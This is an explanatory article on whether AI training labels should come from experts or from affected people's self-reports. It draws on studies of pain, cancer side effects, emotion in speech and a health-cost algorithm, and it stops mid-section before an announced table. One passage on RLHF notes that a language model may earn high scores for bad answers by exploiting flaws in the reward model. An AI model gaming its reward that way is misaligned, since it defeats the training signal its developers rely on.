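# Choosing Between Expert Judgment and Self-Report as the Training Target for AI Models

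## What a training target is and why experts and affected people disagree about it

A training target is the quantity that developers train an AI model to predict or increase. Very often it is based on human judgment. A person judges an example, such as an image, a sentence or a chatbot's answer, and records a value called a label, and the model learns to produce similar judgments. Developers can usually choose whom to ask for labels. The choice matters because experts (people with training or professional knowledge in the subject) and affected people (those whose experience or interests the model's output concerns) often judge the same case differently.

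A patient may rate the pain in one knee 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the radiologist who reads the X-ray finds almost nothing and grades the knee 1 on the usual arthritis scale, which runs from 0 for a healthy joint to 4 for a badly damaged one. They can both be right. Doctors have long known about this mismatch. In *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, Bedson and Croft (2008) reviewed the population studies and found that 15% to 76% of people with knee pain had arthritis visible on X-ray, and 15% to 81% of people with visible arthritis had pain. Some of the spread comes from differences in how the studies took X-rays, defined pain and graded arthritis, so the ranges are a poor guide to how often the mismatch occurs in any one clinic, but they are good evidence that an X-ray grade cannot replace a pain report.

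### One image, two models

Suppose a hospital has thousands of knee X-rays, each with a radiologist's grade and a patient's pain score, and wants a model that can read new ones. The standard method is supervised learning. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that takes in an image and produces a number, which is meaningless at first. A training program measures the gap between that output and the image's label, which is either the grade or the pain score, often by squaring the difference. It then changes each adjustable number slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this for every image, going through the whole collection many times. The program treats every label as correct and never checks it against the knee.

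A model trained to minimize squared gaps predicts roughly the average label among images it treats as alike. Suppose four knees look the same, with grades of 1, 1, 0 and 2 and pain scores of 8, 2, 6 and 4. A model trained on the grades will output 1, while one trained on the pain scores will output 5, the number that gives the smallest sum of squared gaps (20). The two models give different readings of the next patient's knee even though they were trained on the same images with the same program.

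The pain-trained model's answer for the patient with the 8 is 5, which is too low. Some causes of pain do not appear on an X-ray, and no amount of training can recover them from one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call this problem impossibility: the data do not hold enough information to settle the label. But if knees with some faint feature tend to hurt more, training on pain scores rewards the model for picking up that feature, even if radiologists have never graded it. Training on grades gives it no reason to. (Researchers have built a pain-trained model from real knee X-rays.)

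### Training from human feedback

The same choice arises with chatbots, though less obviously. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Both steps are supervised learning. But many things people want from an answer, such as tact or the right amount of caution, have no single correct wording to copy. Because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect comparisons.

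One comparison that Liu and colleagues use comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference.

Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

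P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, so this too is supervised learning, with human choices as the labels. Only the gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. The scores rank answers against each other and have no zero point that means "acceptable".

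In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. It also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior, because the model may otherwise get high scores for bad answers by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The reward model's target is therefore a person's choice, which it is trained to predict, and the language model is trained to increase the resulting score. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same comparisons.

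Paid workers or ordinary users may supply the labels. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes asking them for a thumbs up or down, a rating from 1 to 5, or a mark on a scale showing how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Before training, developers often reduce even an eight-step rating to a record of which answer won. Lambert warns that the winning answer is often only better than its rival, and both can be wrong. Developers now also use ratings from other AI models, and automatic checks for tasks that allow them, such as mathematics. It is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

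### Words for who is judging, and what

The patient's 8 out of 10 is a self-report, which is what a person says about their own experience or state. The radiologist's 1 is an expert annotation, a label from someone chosen for their training or professional knowledge. It is also an observer label, which is any label from someone other than the person being described. A husband's guess at how much his wife's knee hurts is also an observer label. An affected person may not be a user of the model. If a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, the answer affects the child.

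Medicine has its own terms for some kinds of self-report and expert judgment. The eCQI Resource Center's *Patient-reported outcome (PRO)*, an entry in a US government glossary, defines such an outcome as a report on a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else, and gives examples including pain and fatigue. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) also distinguishes between reports by clinicians, reports by other observers, and tests of performance, such as grip strength in kilograms.

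Who gave a label can matter even when the label is right. If a nurse fills in the pain score for a sleeping patient, the score is not a self-report, even if it matches what the patient would have said. Harvey and colleagues list identity as a source of labeling problems to cover such cases. Their example is an AI system filling in ratings that were supposed to capture human preferences.

A construct is the thing one wants to measure, such as pain, and a score is the value that stands for it, such as 8 out of 10. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people who build computer systems tend to treat the two as the same, which makes any mismatch between them hard to notice. Reliability is whether a measurement repeats or, more exactly, the share of variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than random error. A radiologist who grades an X-ray 1,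 and grades it 1 again a month later, is grading reliably. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the intended construct. An arthritis grade is a valid measure of joint damage if knees with higher grades are more damaged.

Whether a measure is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. The same grade can measure damage well but pain poorly. Agreement between raters doesn't establish validity either. If ten radiologists all give the knee a 1, they have shown that they apply the scale the same way, but not how much the knee hurts. Harvey and colleagues complain that teams who collect labels routinely treat agreement as proof of quality, although people can agree because they all make the same mistake.

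### Three reasons the labels differ

When an expert's label differs from an affected person's, the cause may be random error, a difference in what they are measuring, or a difference in standards. Developers often average the labels or take a majority vote in all three cases, but this works only for random error.

Random error has no steady direction. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat each survey answer as a true value plus an error. In their example, a person who watches three hours of television a day answers "two" in one survey and "four" in another. The patient with the bad knee might likewise tick 8 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday with no change in the knee, and a tired radiologist might misjudge an image. These errors fall on both sides of the true value, so they tend to cancel when scores are averaged. If single scores are typically off by 2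 points and the errors are independent, the average of four is typically off by 1, and the average of a hundred by 0.2. Supervised learning already does some of this averaging across similar examples, so random error in the labels mostly means that developers need more of them.

Errors cancel out only if they are not biased in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of height, where repeated measurements of a person converge on the true height only if the ruler is accurate. With a ruler that reads two centimeters too long, a thousand measurements give a very precise but wrong answer. People can be biased in the same way. Asking one strict radiologist to grade an image ten times will not remove the strictness, and asking ten radiologists will remove it only if the strict and lenient ones happen to balance.

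In the knee example, the labels disagree mainly because they measure different things. The radiologist grades visible joint damage and the patient reports pain, so both labels could be free of error and still disagree. Averaging them does harm here because it can give very different patients the same label. On a ten-point scale, the radiologist's grade of 1 out of 4 becomes 2.5, and averaging that with the patient's pain score of 8 gives 5.25. Another patient with a grade of 3, which becomes 7.5, and a pain score of 3 also gets 5.25. A model trained on these averages learns to treat a patient in severe pain with a nearly normal X-ray the same as a patient with a worn joint and little pain. Adding more radiologists and questionnaires would only make the 5.25 more precise. Consistent bias is a milder version of the same problem. If patients overstate their pain because they expect doctors to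 discount it, their scores measure pain plus that expectation.

People can apply different standards even when they are judging the same thing and have the same facts. Chew and colleagues imagine two people labeling the sentence "You're being ridiculous" who disagree about whether it is offensive, and who each give the same answer when asked again. To describe such cases, they replace the single true value with a stable value for each person. Doctors and patients can differ in the same way. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine that makes them tired, and it offers two answers, one that lists the risks and sends them to their physician, and another that helps them weigh the tiredness against the benefit. The physician may prefer the first and the patient the second, even if both accept every medical statement in the two answers. They disagree about how much risk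 a person should be free to take on. Jacobs and Wallach would call that a dispute about values, and they want people to argue about such disputes openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics.

Majority voting hides disagreement between labelers. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hate-speech labels, says that averaging "presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". It suggests that reward models have the same problem but doesn't test this. *Jury Learning* (2022) asks whose labels a model should learn to emulate, and objects that majority voting answers the question without anyone having decided it. Experts can lose the vote too, because the people who really know the subject may be outnumbered on complex tasks, as *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) notes.

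A simple calculation gives some reason to take the hypothesis about reward models seriously. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual preference formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. If 60 of 100 raters always prefer answer A and the other 40 always prefer answer B, the reward model scores A about 0.4 points higher to reproduce the 60% preference. It would learn the same gap from 100 raters who each chose A 60% of the time. The last training step then widens A's lead. If A and B are the only possible answers, both start out equally likely, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, then by Liu and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, the language model would choose A about 98% of the time, and the 40 raters who wanted B would almost never see it.

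Real labels mix all three causes of disagreement, and the disagreement alone does not show which one is responsible. If two of three raters call a post hateful, the third may have a different threshold or may have misread it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates error from variation by the reason behind a label. Labels caused by carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface are errors, while those that reflect real ambiguity or differences between people are variation that developers should keep. Asking the same person again some weeks later helps to identify careless errors, because they rarely recur exactly and settled views usually do. But it does not separate a difference in what people are measuring from a difference in standards, since the radiologist would again rate the knee 1 and the patient 8, and the physician and the patient would each repeat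 their answer about the medicine. Somebody has to ask them what they were judging to tell those two causes apart.

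## Stating what the model should predict and who can know it

It is much cheaper to settle what people are judging before collecting labels than afterward. The developers' first task is therefore to write one sentence stating what the model will predict, what decision the prediction will inform, and what moment it refers to. For the knee model, the sentence might be: "The model will predict the patient's average pain while walking during the past week, from 0 to 10, so that a physician can decide today whether to change the painkillers." The patient can supply that number, but a radiologist can't. The reverse would be true if the model predicted the width of the gap between the bones on today's X-ray.

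Developers stating what a model should predict can easily leave out the time the prediction refers to and the decision it will inform, and either can change which label is right. A patient's knee may feel fine in the waiting room after keeping them awake all week. If the decision is whether to operate, what matters is how the knee would feel afterward, not how it feels today. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on software that supports human decisions, separates the outcome people care about from the proxy label, the stand-in that happens to be in the data. Developers are less likely to mistake one for the other if they write down what the model should predict before looking at the hospital's records.

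### One word, several quantities

A statement of what the model should predict can look complete but still contain an ambiguous word. The "severity" of a knee problem could be the damage to the joint, the pain, or how far the patient can walk. The "harm" in a message could be the reader's distress or an injury that follows from it. A "helpful" answer could be one the user liked on reading it or one that solved the problem the next day, and people often like answers that don't work.

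Even models built to detect "pain" can predict different things. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists the public datasets that researchers use to build pain detectors. In BioVid, healthy adults received heat on the skin, and the label is the strength of the heat, which the researchers adjusted for each person. In EmoPain, people with chronic back pain rated their own pain, and untrained observers rated it too. A dataset of people with shoulder pain has self-reports, observers' ratings and a coding of facial movements, so a developer could train three different "pain" models on the same videos. A model trained on BioVid's labels predicts how strong the heat was. That may be useful, but it is not what a hospital needs if it wants to know which patients are suffering.

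### Four kinds of target

Once the sentence is precise, it is usually possible to work out who can know the answer. Most targets are one of four kinds:

- A felt experience, such as how much a knee hurts. The person who has it has the best access.
- An observable fact, such as whether a bone is broken. The best access belongs to whoever has the right instrument and the training to use it, and a second person can check the result.
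- A future outcome, such as whether a patient will walk without a cane in a year. Nobody has access yet. The best labels are records of what happened to earlier patients, and an expert's forecast is a substitute for them.
- A standard of conduct, such as how much risk a chatbot may help someone take. Nobody can find this out by measuring. Someone with the authority to do so has to set the standard, and trained people can then judge whether an answer meets it.

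A fracture is the easy case because a radiologist with a good image can judge it better than a patient who feels certain that the wrist is broken. The patient's pain is some evidence of a break. The radiologist's opinion is still only a label for the break, and a more detailed scan can show that it is wrong. Knee pain is a felt experience, so the patient's report takes priority, for reasons that need more defense than they usually get (see below).

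The benefit of surgery is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the operation. Suppose a patient's pain falls from 8 to 3 out of 10 in the year after a knee operation. The benefit is 5 points if the pain would otherwise have stayed at 8, but only 3 if it would have fallen to 6 anyway. The patient can report the new pain score and the surgeon can inspect the joint, but neither can observe how the pain would have changed without surgery. Researchers have to estimate that from comparable patients who did not have the operation, ideally in a randomized trial. A model trained on surgeons' opinions about who will benefit learns to predict those opinions rather than the benefit itself.

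The kind of target for predicting offence at a message depends on the question. Whether a particular recipient took offence is a felt experience, which the recipient knows. The share of a group of readers who would take offence is an observable fact about the group, which a survey can establish. Whether the message breaks a website's rules is a matter of conduct, which moderators who know the rules can judge. These answers can differ, since a recipient may laugh at a slur that the rules forbid or feel hurt by a remark that the rules allow.

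A safe answer about medication involves all four kinds. In the earlier example, a person asks a chatbot whether to stop a medicine that makes them tired. That person is the one who can report how tired they feel. A pharmacist can check whether the answer describes the drug correctly. Whether people who follow such advice come to harm is a future outcome, which could be checked in medical records. How far the chatbot should defer to the person's own choice is a standard of conduct, which pharmacy training does not settle. A labeler who gives the answer a single "safety" rating from 1 to 5 has to combine all four judgments, and no one can recover them from the rating afterward. Asking different people separate questions would cost more but be worth it.

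### When cost stood in for illness

The standard example of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

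The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. As with surgery, judging benefit means comparing how a patient would fare with and without the intervention. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid this comparison by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The software's developers then made a second substitution, replacing needs with the next year's medical costs as what the software was trained to predict.

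The model predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a check against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, because costs measure the care people receive. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to some mixture of barriers to care, distrust and how doctors treat them. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced this difference more closely.

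They then trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, leaving out race each time and changing only the label:

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% |

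The health label's top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost label, which is a drawback if the aim is to save money. The paper also reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. None of the retrained models came close to a 46.5% Black share.

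The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When it and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%. Doctors' review had made much less difference, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

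The researchers changed the label but never the model design, so they did not directly compare the effects of the two. The argument that the label mattered more is that better cost predictions could not have removed the gap, while changing only the label removed much of it. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using two simple regression models that differed only in their label. The health-trained model underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.13 more than White patients', and the cost-trained model's gap was 0.47 wider. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. They used the synthetic records that the 2019 team released, so their study is more a reanalysis of the same case than a new one.

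Other work suggests that a health label can have the same flaw. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. Compared with a measure that also counted blood tests, the model underestimated risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Giving the model each person's race did not fix this. A count of chronic conditions may have the same problem, because conditions usually enter the record only after diagnosis. The 2019 study partly addresses this concern, since it also found that Black patients had worse laboratory results and blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

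If developers have only a stand-in for what they want to predict, adding more data about each patient may make the model worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyzed the hospital data and found that leaving out some predictors can make a model trained to predict cost both fairer and more accurate about medical need. One plausible reason is that some predictors reflect access to care more than illness. But developers have to know that the label is a stand-in before they can think of leaving predictors out. They can't learn this by testing the model on more of the same labels because, as Modenesi and colleagues point out, an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

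### Who can say how much it hurts

Unlike illness, pain can't be detected by a blood test, and the argument for relying on the patient starts from what pain is. The International Association for the Study of Pain, a professional body whose definition the World Health Organization has adopted, defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or possible tissue damage, or resembles one that does. Since a resemblance is enough, a person can be in pain without any tissue damage. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports how a task force arrived at this definition after two years of argument.

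Six notes accompany the definition. They describe pain as a personal experience influenced by biological, psychological and social factors, and say that people learn the concept through their lives. Activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, according to the notes, and pain can do harm, though it is usually useful. Speech is only one way of expressing pain, so a baby who cannot report it may still feel it. The remaining note is about how to treat people's reports of pain, and its wording has changed. Under the 1979 version, if people regard their experience as pain and report it as such, others should accept it as pain. In a 2019 draft, reports were to be "accepted as such and respected". After a public consultation, in which some comments raised the problem of people misrepresenting pain for gain, the final note says only that reports should be respected.

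A doctor can respect a report of pain while doubting it, but a developer has to decide whether to use it as a label. For that decision, the note is less useful than an objection from the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted. They said the old definition failed to separate what it is to be in pain from how to tell whether someone is. The first question concerns the construct, and the second concerns the label. Because pain is an experience, everyone else has to judge it from indirect evidence, such as a grimace, a limp or a brain scan, though this does not prove that people's reports of their pain are accurate. Scans still depend on those reports, because researchers can only learn which patterns of brain activity go with pain by comparing them with what people report. Raja and colleagues cite another of the association's task forces, which concluded that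 imaging cannot replace a verbal report.

A moral argument also concerns who gets believed. Many people with chronic pain say that clinicians doubt them, according to *The downgrading of pain sufferers’ credibility*. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) named one form of such doubt "testimonial injustice", in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker's word too little credit. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* retells her example of a White police officer who, out of racial prejudice, doesn't believe a Black driver who truthfully says the car is his. Not all doubt is testimonial injustice. The same paper notes that a known liar has earned low credibility, and *Inaudible and invisible*, which applies Fricker's ideas to pain, treats prejudice as a necessary condition of the wrong.

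So Fricker's argument gives a reason to distrust one common way of overruling patients' reports, but it does not show that the reports are right. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research showing that physicians perceive Black patients' tolerance of pain differently from other patients'. A model trained on such physicians' pain ratings would learn that difference and apply it to every new patient. *Inaudible and invisible* also takes up Fricker's idea that a community sometimes lacks the concepts to make sense of an experience, so the person who has it cannot explain it properly even to themselves. This is a reason to doubt self-reports, because even honest people will give poor labels if a questionnaire offers the wrong options.

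### Doubts about introspection

A more radical doubt is that people may not know their own experience very well. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that they make gross mistakes about it even when they are calm, careful and sincere. Most people he asks think they see a wide area clearly at any one moment. When he has them attend to what they are not looking straight at, most come to agree that the clear area is tiny. At a seminar where philosophers spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from images and emotions, 17 concluded that it does and 8 disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own everyday experience.

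Pain is the usual counterexample, and Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be badly wrong about a very vivid pain. But he points out that people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles and struggle to say exactly where a pain is, and that a football player may sincerely deny being hurt. He suspects that people feel sure of these judgments largely because nobody ever proves them wrong, which is a good reason not to treat a patient's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

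Self-reports don't have to be infallible to serve as labels, only better than the alternatives. An observer who rates the football player's pain has to guess at the same experience from the outside, and usually gets no correction either. Researchers have measured how far off observers are. Mistaking a tingle for a mild pain might shift a score by a point or so, a much smaller error than confusing pain with joint damage. In the vision exercise, people corrected their first reports by attending more carefully, which suggests that better questions may help. But Schwitzgebel sees no solid scientific evidence yet that training or care can protect people from most such errors.

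The reply works better for some experiences than for others. Schwitzgebel describes denying that he is angry about doing the dishes when his wife can see that he is, and he thinks she is usually right. Someone who knows the person well may sometimes be the better source on anger, so a developer who wants to predict anger should not assume that the argument about severe pain applies. People who know what they feel can also misreport it, which is a separate problem.

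Even where patients are the best judges of how their pain feels, that authority does not extend to what is causing it or what will help. Pressure on a nerve root in the back can produce pain in the foot, so a patient whose foot hurts can be wrong to conclude that it is injured. A patient who is sure that an injection will work is making a forecast, which should be checked against what happened to similar patients who did and did not have one. Patients do have a special claim to say which outcomes matter to them and what risks they would accept, but those are different labels and need their own questions. *Reflections on Epistemic Injustice to Advance Person-Centred Care* describes an approach to care that recognizes patients as experts in their "experiences, preferences, and needs". "Needs" is another ambiguous word. A patient can report needing relief, but whether they need an operation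 depends on what the operation would do.

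## Measuring how far observers' judgments depart from what people report

In a paired comparison, an observer and the affected person rate the same cases on the same scale, and the developer measures how far the two ratings differ in each case. For a felt experience such as pain, which the person is best placed to know, the difference is a fair estimate of the error a model would pick up by learning from observers, though it does not prove that the observer is wrong.

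### Setting up the pairs

The observer and the person being observed have to answer the same question about the same moment, without knowing each other's answers. Timing matters because a painkiller can change the right answer within an hour. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, Ahlers, van Gulik and colleagues (2008) studied 113 patients in a Dutch intensive care unit. Two researchers watched each patient for about a minute and scored the pain, then asked the nurse for a score, and finally asked the patient, if the patient could answer. Some patients were rated as many as 15 times, so the team analyzed one randomly chosen set of scores per patient to keep an unusually stoic patient from being counted repeatedly.

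It is hard to keep observers from learning the patient's answer. Hsu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, filmed 279 patients talking to a triage nurse in Taiwan and had five physicians rate the pain from the videos. The researchers hid the written pain score but did not cut spoken scores from the soundtrack, so the physicians may have heard some patients say theirs. That probably inflated the agreement between the physicians' ratings and the patients' own scores. The patients also wore masks because of the pandemic, which probably made the agreement look worse.

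### Average difference, exact agreement and correlation

Suppose five patients rate their pain 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a nurse rates the same patients 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, is 1, the highest possible value. But the nurse rates every patient's pain 2 points lower than the patient does. If the ward offers a stronger painkiller at 5 or above, four patients qualify by their own ratings and only two by the nurse's.

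Developers should report the average difference, the share of exact matches and the correlation separately. If observers always rate 2 points below what people report, a developer can add 2 to every label. If the correlation is close to zero, no such correction will help, because the labels carry almost no information about those reports.

The average difference can mislead too, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In Hsu and colleagues' study, patients rated their pain only 0.74 points higher than physicians did on average, but physicians rated 37% of patients at least 2 points lower than the patients rated themselves, and 19% at least 2 points higher. The smallest change that matters to patients is roughly 1.3 to 1.65 points. The correlation between physicians' and patients' ratings was 0.46.

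Emotion researchers often use a single figure, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which falls when two sets of scores are out of step and also when one is consistently higher:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

For the five patients, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the means differ by 2, so the CCC is 4/8, or 0.5. An observer who is right on average but often wrong about individuals could also get 0.5, so the CCC alone does not show what kind of error the observer makes.

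Developers also need all these numbers for each subgroup. If physicians underrate one group's pain by 1 point and an equally large group's by 3, adding the average of 2 points to every rating leaves the first group's labels 1 point too high and the second's 1 point too low.

### How much professionals underestimate pain

Health professionals usually rate pain lower than patients do. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* describes this tendency in some 40 years of research. A 2018 review covered 80 studies from 1990 to 2016, with 20,496 patients, in which patients and professionals rated the same pain within 24 hours of each other. It ignored gaps smaller than 10% of the scale. Professionals gave lower ratings in 62 studies (78%) and higher ratings in one, and the other 17 found no difference. Of the 11 best studies, which had blind ratings, sound sampling and more than 200 patients,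 10 found underestimation, so poor methods are unlikely to explain the result. These counts of studies do not show how often a professional underrates an individual patient's pain. A newer review, Wooldridge and Branney's *Congruence between nurses' and patients' assessment of postoperative pain* (2020), found only seven studies that met its criteria.

The 2018 review also found that the gap tended to grow as pain got worse. This is worrying because the patients in the most pain most need treatment, but part of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. Observers cannot overestimate a 10 or underestimate a 0. Also, some patients who report a 9 would have said 8 an hour later, so even an unbiased observer would rate that group a little lower. Hsu and colleagues' data show the effect at the bottom of the scale: of the 52 patients whose pain physicians rated much higher than the patients did,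 49 had reported no pain. Plotting each difference against the average of the two ratings, instead of the patient's rating alone, reduces this problem. The artifact cannot easily explain why professionals' ratings are lower overall.

Similar average ratings can hide large individual errors when overestimates partly offset underestimates. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues, 2022), a small study from two Saudi emergency departments, physicians rated the pain of 77 patients without asking for the patients' scores. The physicians' average rating was 6.3, close to the patients' 7.0, but they underestimated the pain in 70.1% of cases, overestimated it in 16.9% and matched it in 13.0%. The 54 patients whose pain was underestimated rated it 8.2 on average, while the physicians rated it 5.9. The other 23, whose pain was matched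 or overestimated, rated it 4.1 on average, while the physicians rated it 7.2.

Twelve of the group of 23 reported more pain after treatment than before, which is odd. The questionnaire asked patients for both scores, and some may have swapped them, in which case the physicians underestimated pain even more often. Alotaibi and colleagues suspect instead that patients overrated their pain, since every patient whose pain was underestimated improved with treatment. That improvement is weak evidence, because these patients' average score would also have fallen from 8.2 to 1.3 if the 8.2 was accurate and the painkillers worked.

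In the Dutch intensive care unit, 75 patients could rate their own pain. Nurses gave the same score as the patient 42% of the time and came within a point 73% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55. But 33% of patients rated their pain 4 or higher, above the level that staff considered acceptable, and nurses gave such scores to only 18%. The two researchers, who had watched for a minute, matched the patient just 19% of the time. The nurses may have done better because they had spent hours with the patients. The researchers matched each other 59% of the time and came within a point 94% of the time, so a developer who checked only whether they agreed with each other would have thought their labels were good.

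### Race and the size of the gap

The gap can differ between groups of patients. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, cite an earlier paired comparison in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. To explore possible reasons for such differences, they asked 222 White medical students and residents to read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient, and rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10. The trainees also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half rated one or more of the false statements as at least possibly true.

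Trainees who believed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and their treatment recommendations for the Black patient were less accurate. Those who believed few of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, which the researchers had not expected, and showed no racial difference in treatment accuracy. These opposite differences canceled out, so there was no clear racial difference in pain ratings across all 222 trainees. The patients were invented, so there were no self-reports to show which ratings were closer to the truth. The experiment does show that bias in expert labels can depend on which experts supplied them.

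Choosing labelers by race may not remove racial bias from pain ratings. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that both Black and White Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. However, a follow-up analysis in *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) found that non-White trainees held the false beliefs about as often as White trainees did, but that these beliefs did not predict biased ratings among them. The sample included only 111 non-White trainees, though the difference between the groups was statistically significant. A developer would have to measure the gap between judgments and self-reports for the particular labelers and patients involved.

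### Side effects of cancer treatment

Cancer clinicians grade the side effects of treatment on a standard scale, and patients can report the same symptoms on a companion questionnaire. Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, compared 519 questionnaires from 122 patients at a French hospital with the grades their oncologists recorded. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and which gives more weight to larger disagreements.

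| Symptom | Weighted kappa | Patient called it severe | Clinician called it severe | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve damage (numbness, tingling) | 0.43 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Diarrhea | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mouth sores | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nausea | 0.31 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Vomiting | 0.23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Patients and clinicians agreed about whether a symptom was severe in 98.7% of 2,076 assessments, nearly always because both thought it was not severe. At least one of them called the symptom severe in 28 assessments, and both did in only one. For nerve damage, patients and clinicians each reported nine severe cases, but no case was reported as severe by both, so comparing totals would have shown perfect agreement.

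Clinicians sometimes gave the higher grade. They rated nausea as moderate 13 times, compared with 45 times for patients, but rated nerve damage as moderate 52 times, compared with 18 for patients. Some of the disagreement probably comes from timing. Patients filled in the questionnaire two days before and two days after each treatment, while clinicians graded symptoms at the visit just before the next treatment and were not told whether to record the worst day or the current state. Vomiting may have the lowest kappa partly because it was rare, since a few mismatches lower kappa sharply when almost every score is zero.

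Other cancer studies also find that agreement depends on the symptom. In *Health-Related Quality of Life during Chemoradiation in Locally Advanced Rectal Cancer*, the correlation between patients' and clinicians' records was highest for diarrhea, at 0.58, and very poor for insomnia, which clinicians have little way to judge unless they ask about sleep. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three trials in which physicians underreported symptoms in 41% to 74% of cases. *A study demonstrating users’ preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire* reports much closer agreement for lung cancer. Grades for shortness of breath matched exactly in 69.8% of cases, and at least 96.8% of grades for every item were within one step, though that is not hard to achieve on such a short scale.

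### Emotion in speech

Most recordings used to train emotion models have only observers' labels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on such labels can predict what speakers report about their own emotions. The models predicted activation, which runs from calm to excited, and valence, which runs from negative to positive.

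The researchers trained three models on a podcast collection with 237 hours of speech, one on the sound and two on the transcripts. They tested the models on two other collections in which speakers had rated themselves. MuSE contains 273 monologues of about two minutes, and the speakers gave their ratings right after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the speakers rated 2,411 short clips after watching themselves on video. The table gives the CCC between observers and speakers, followed by the best result from the podcast-trained models on each kind of label.

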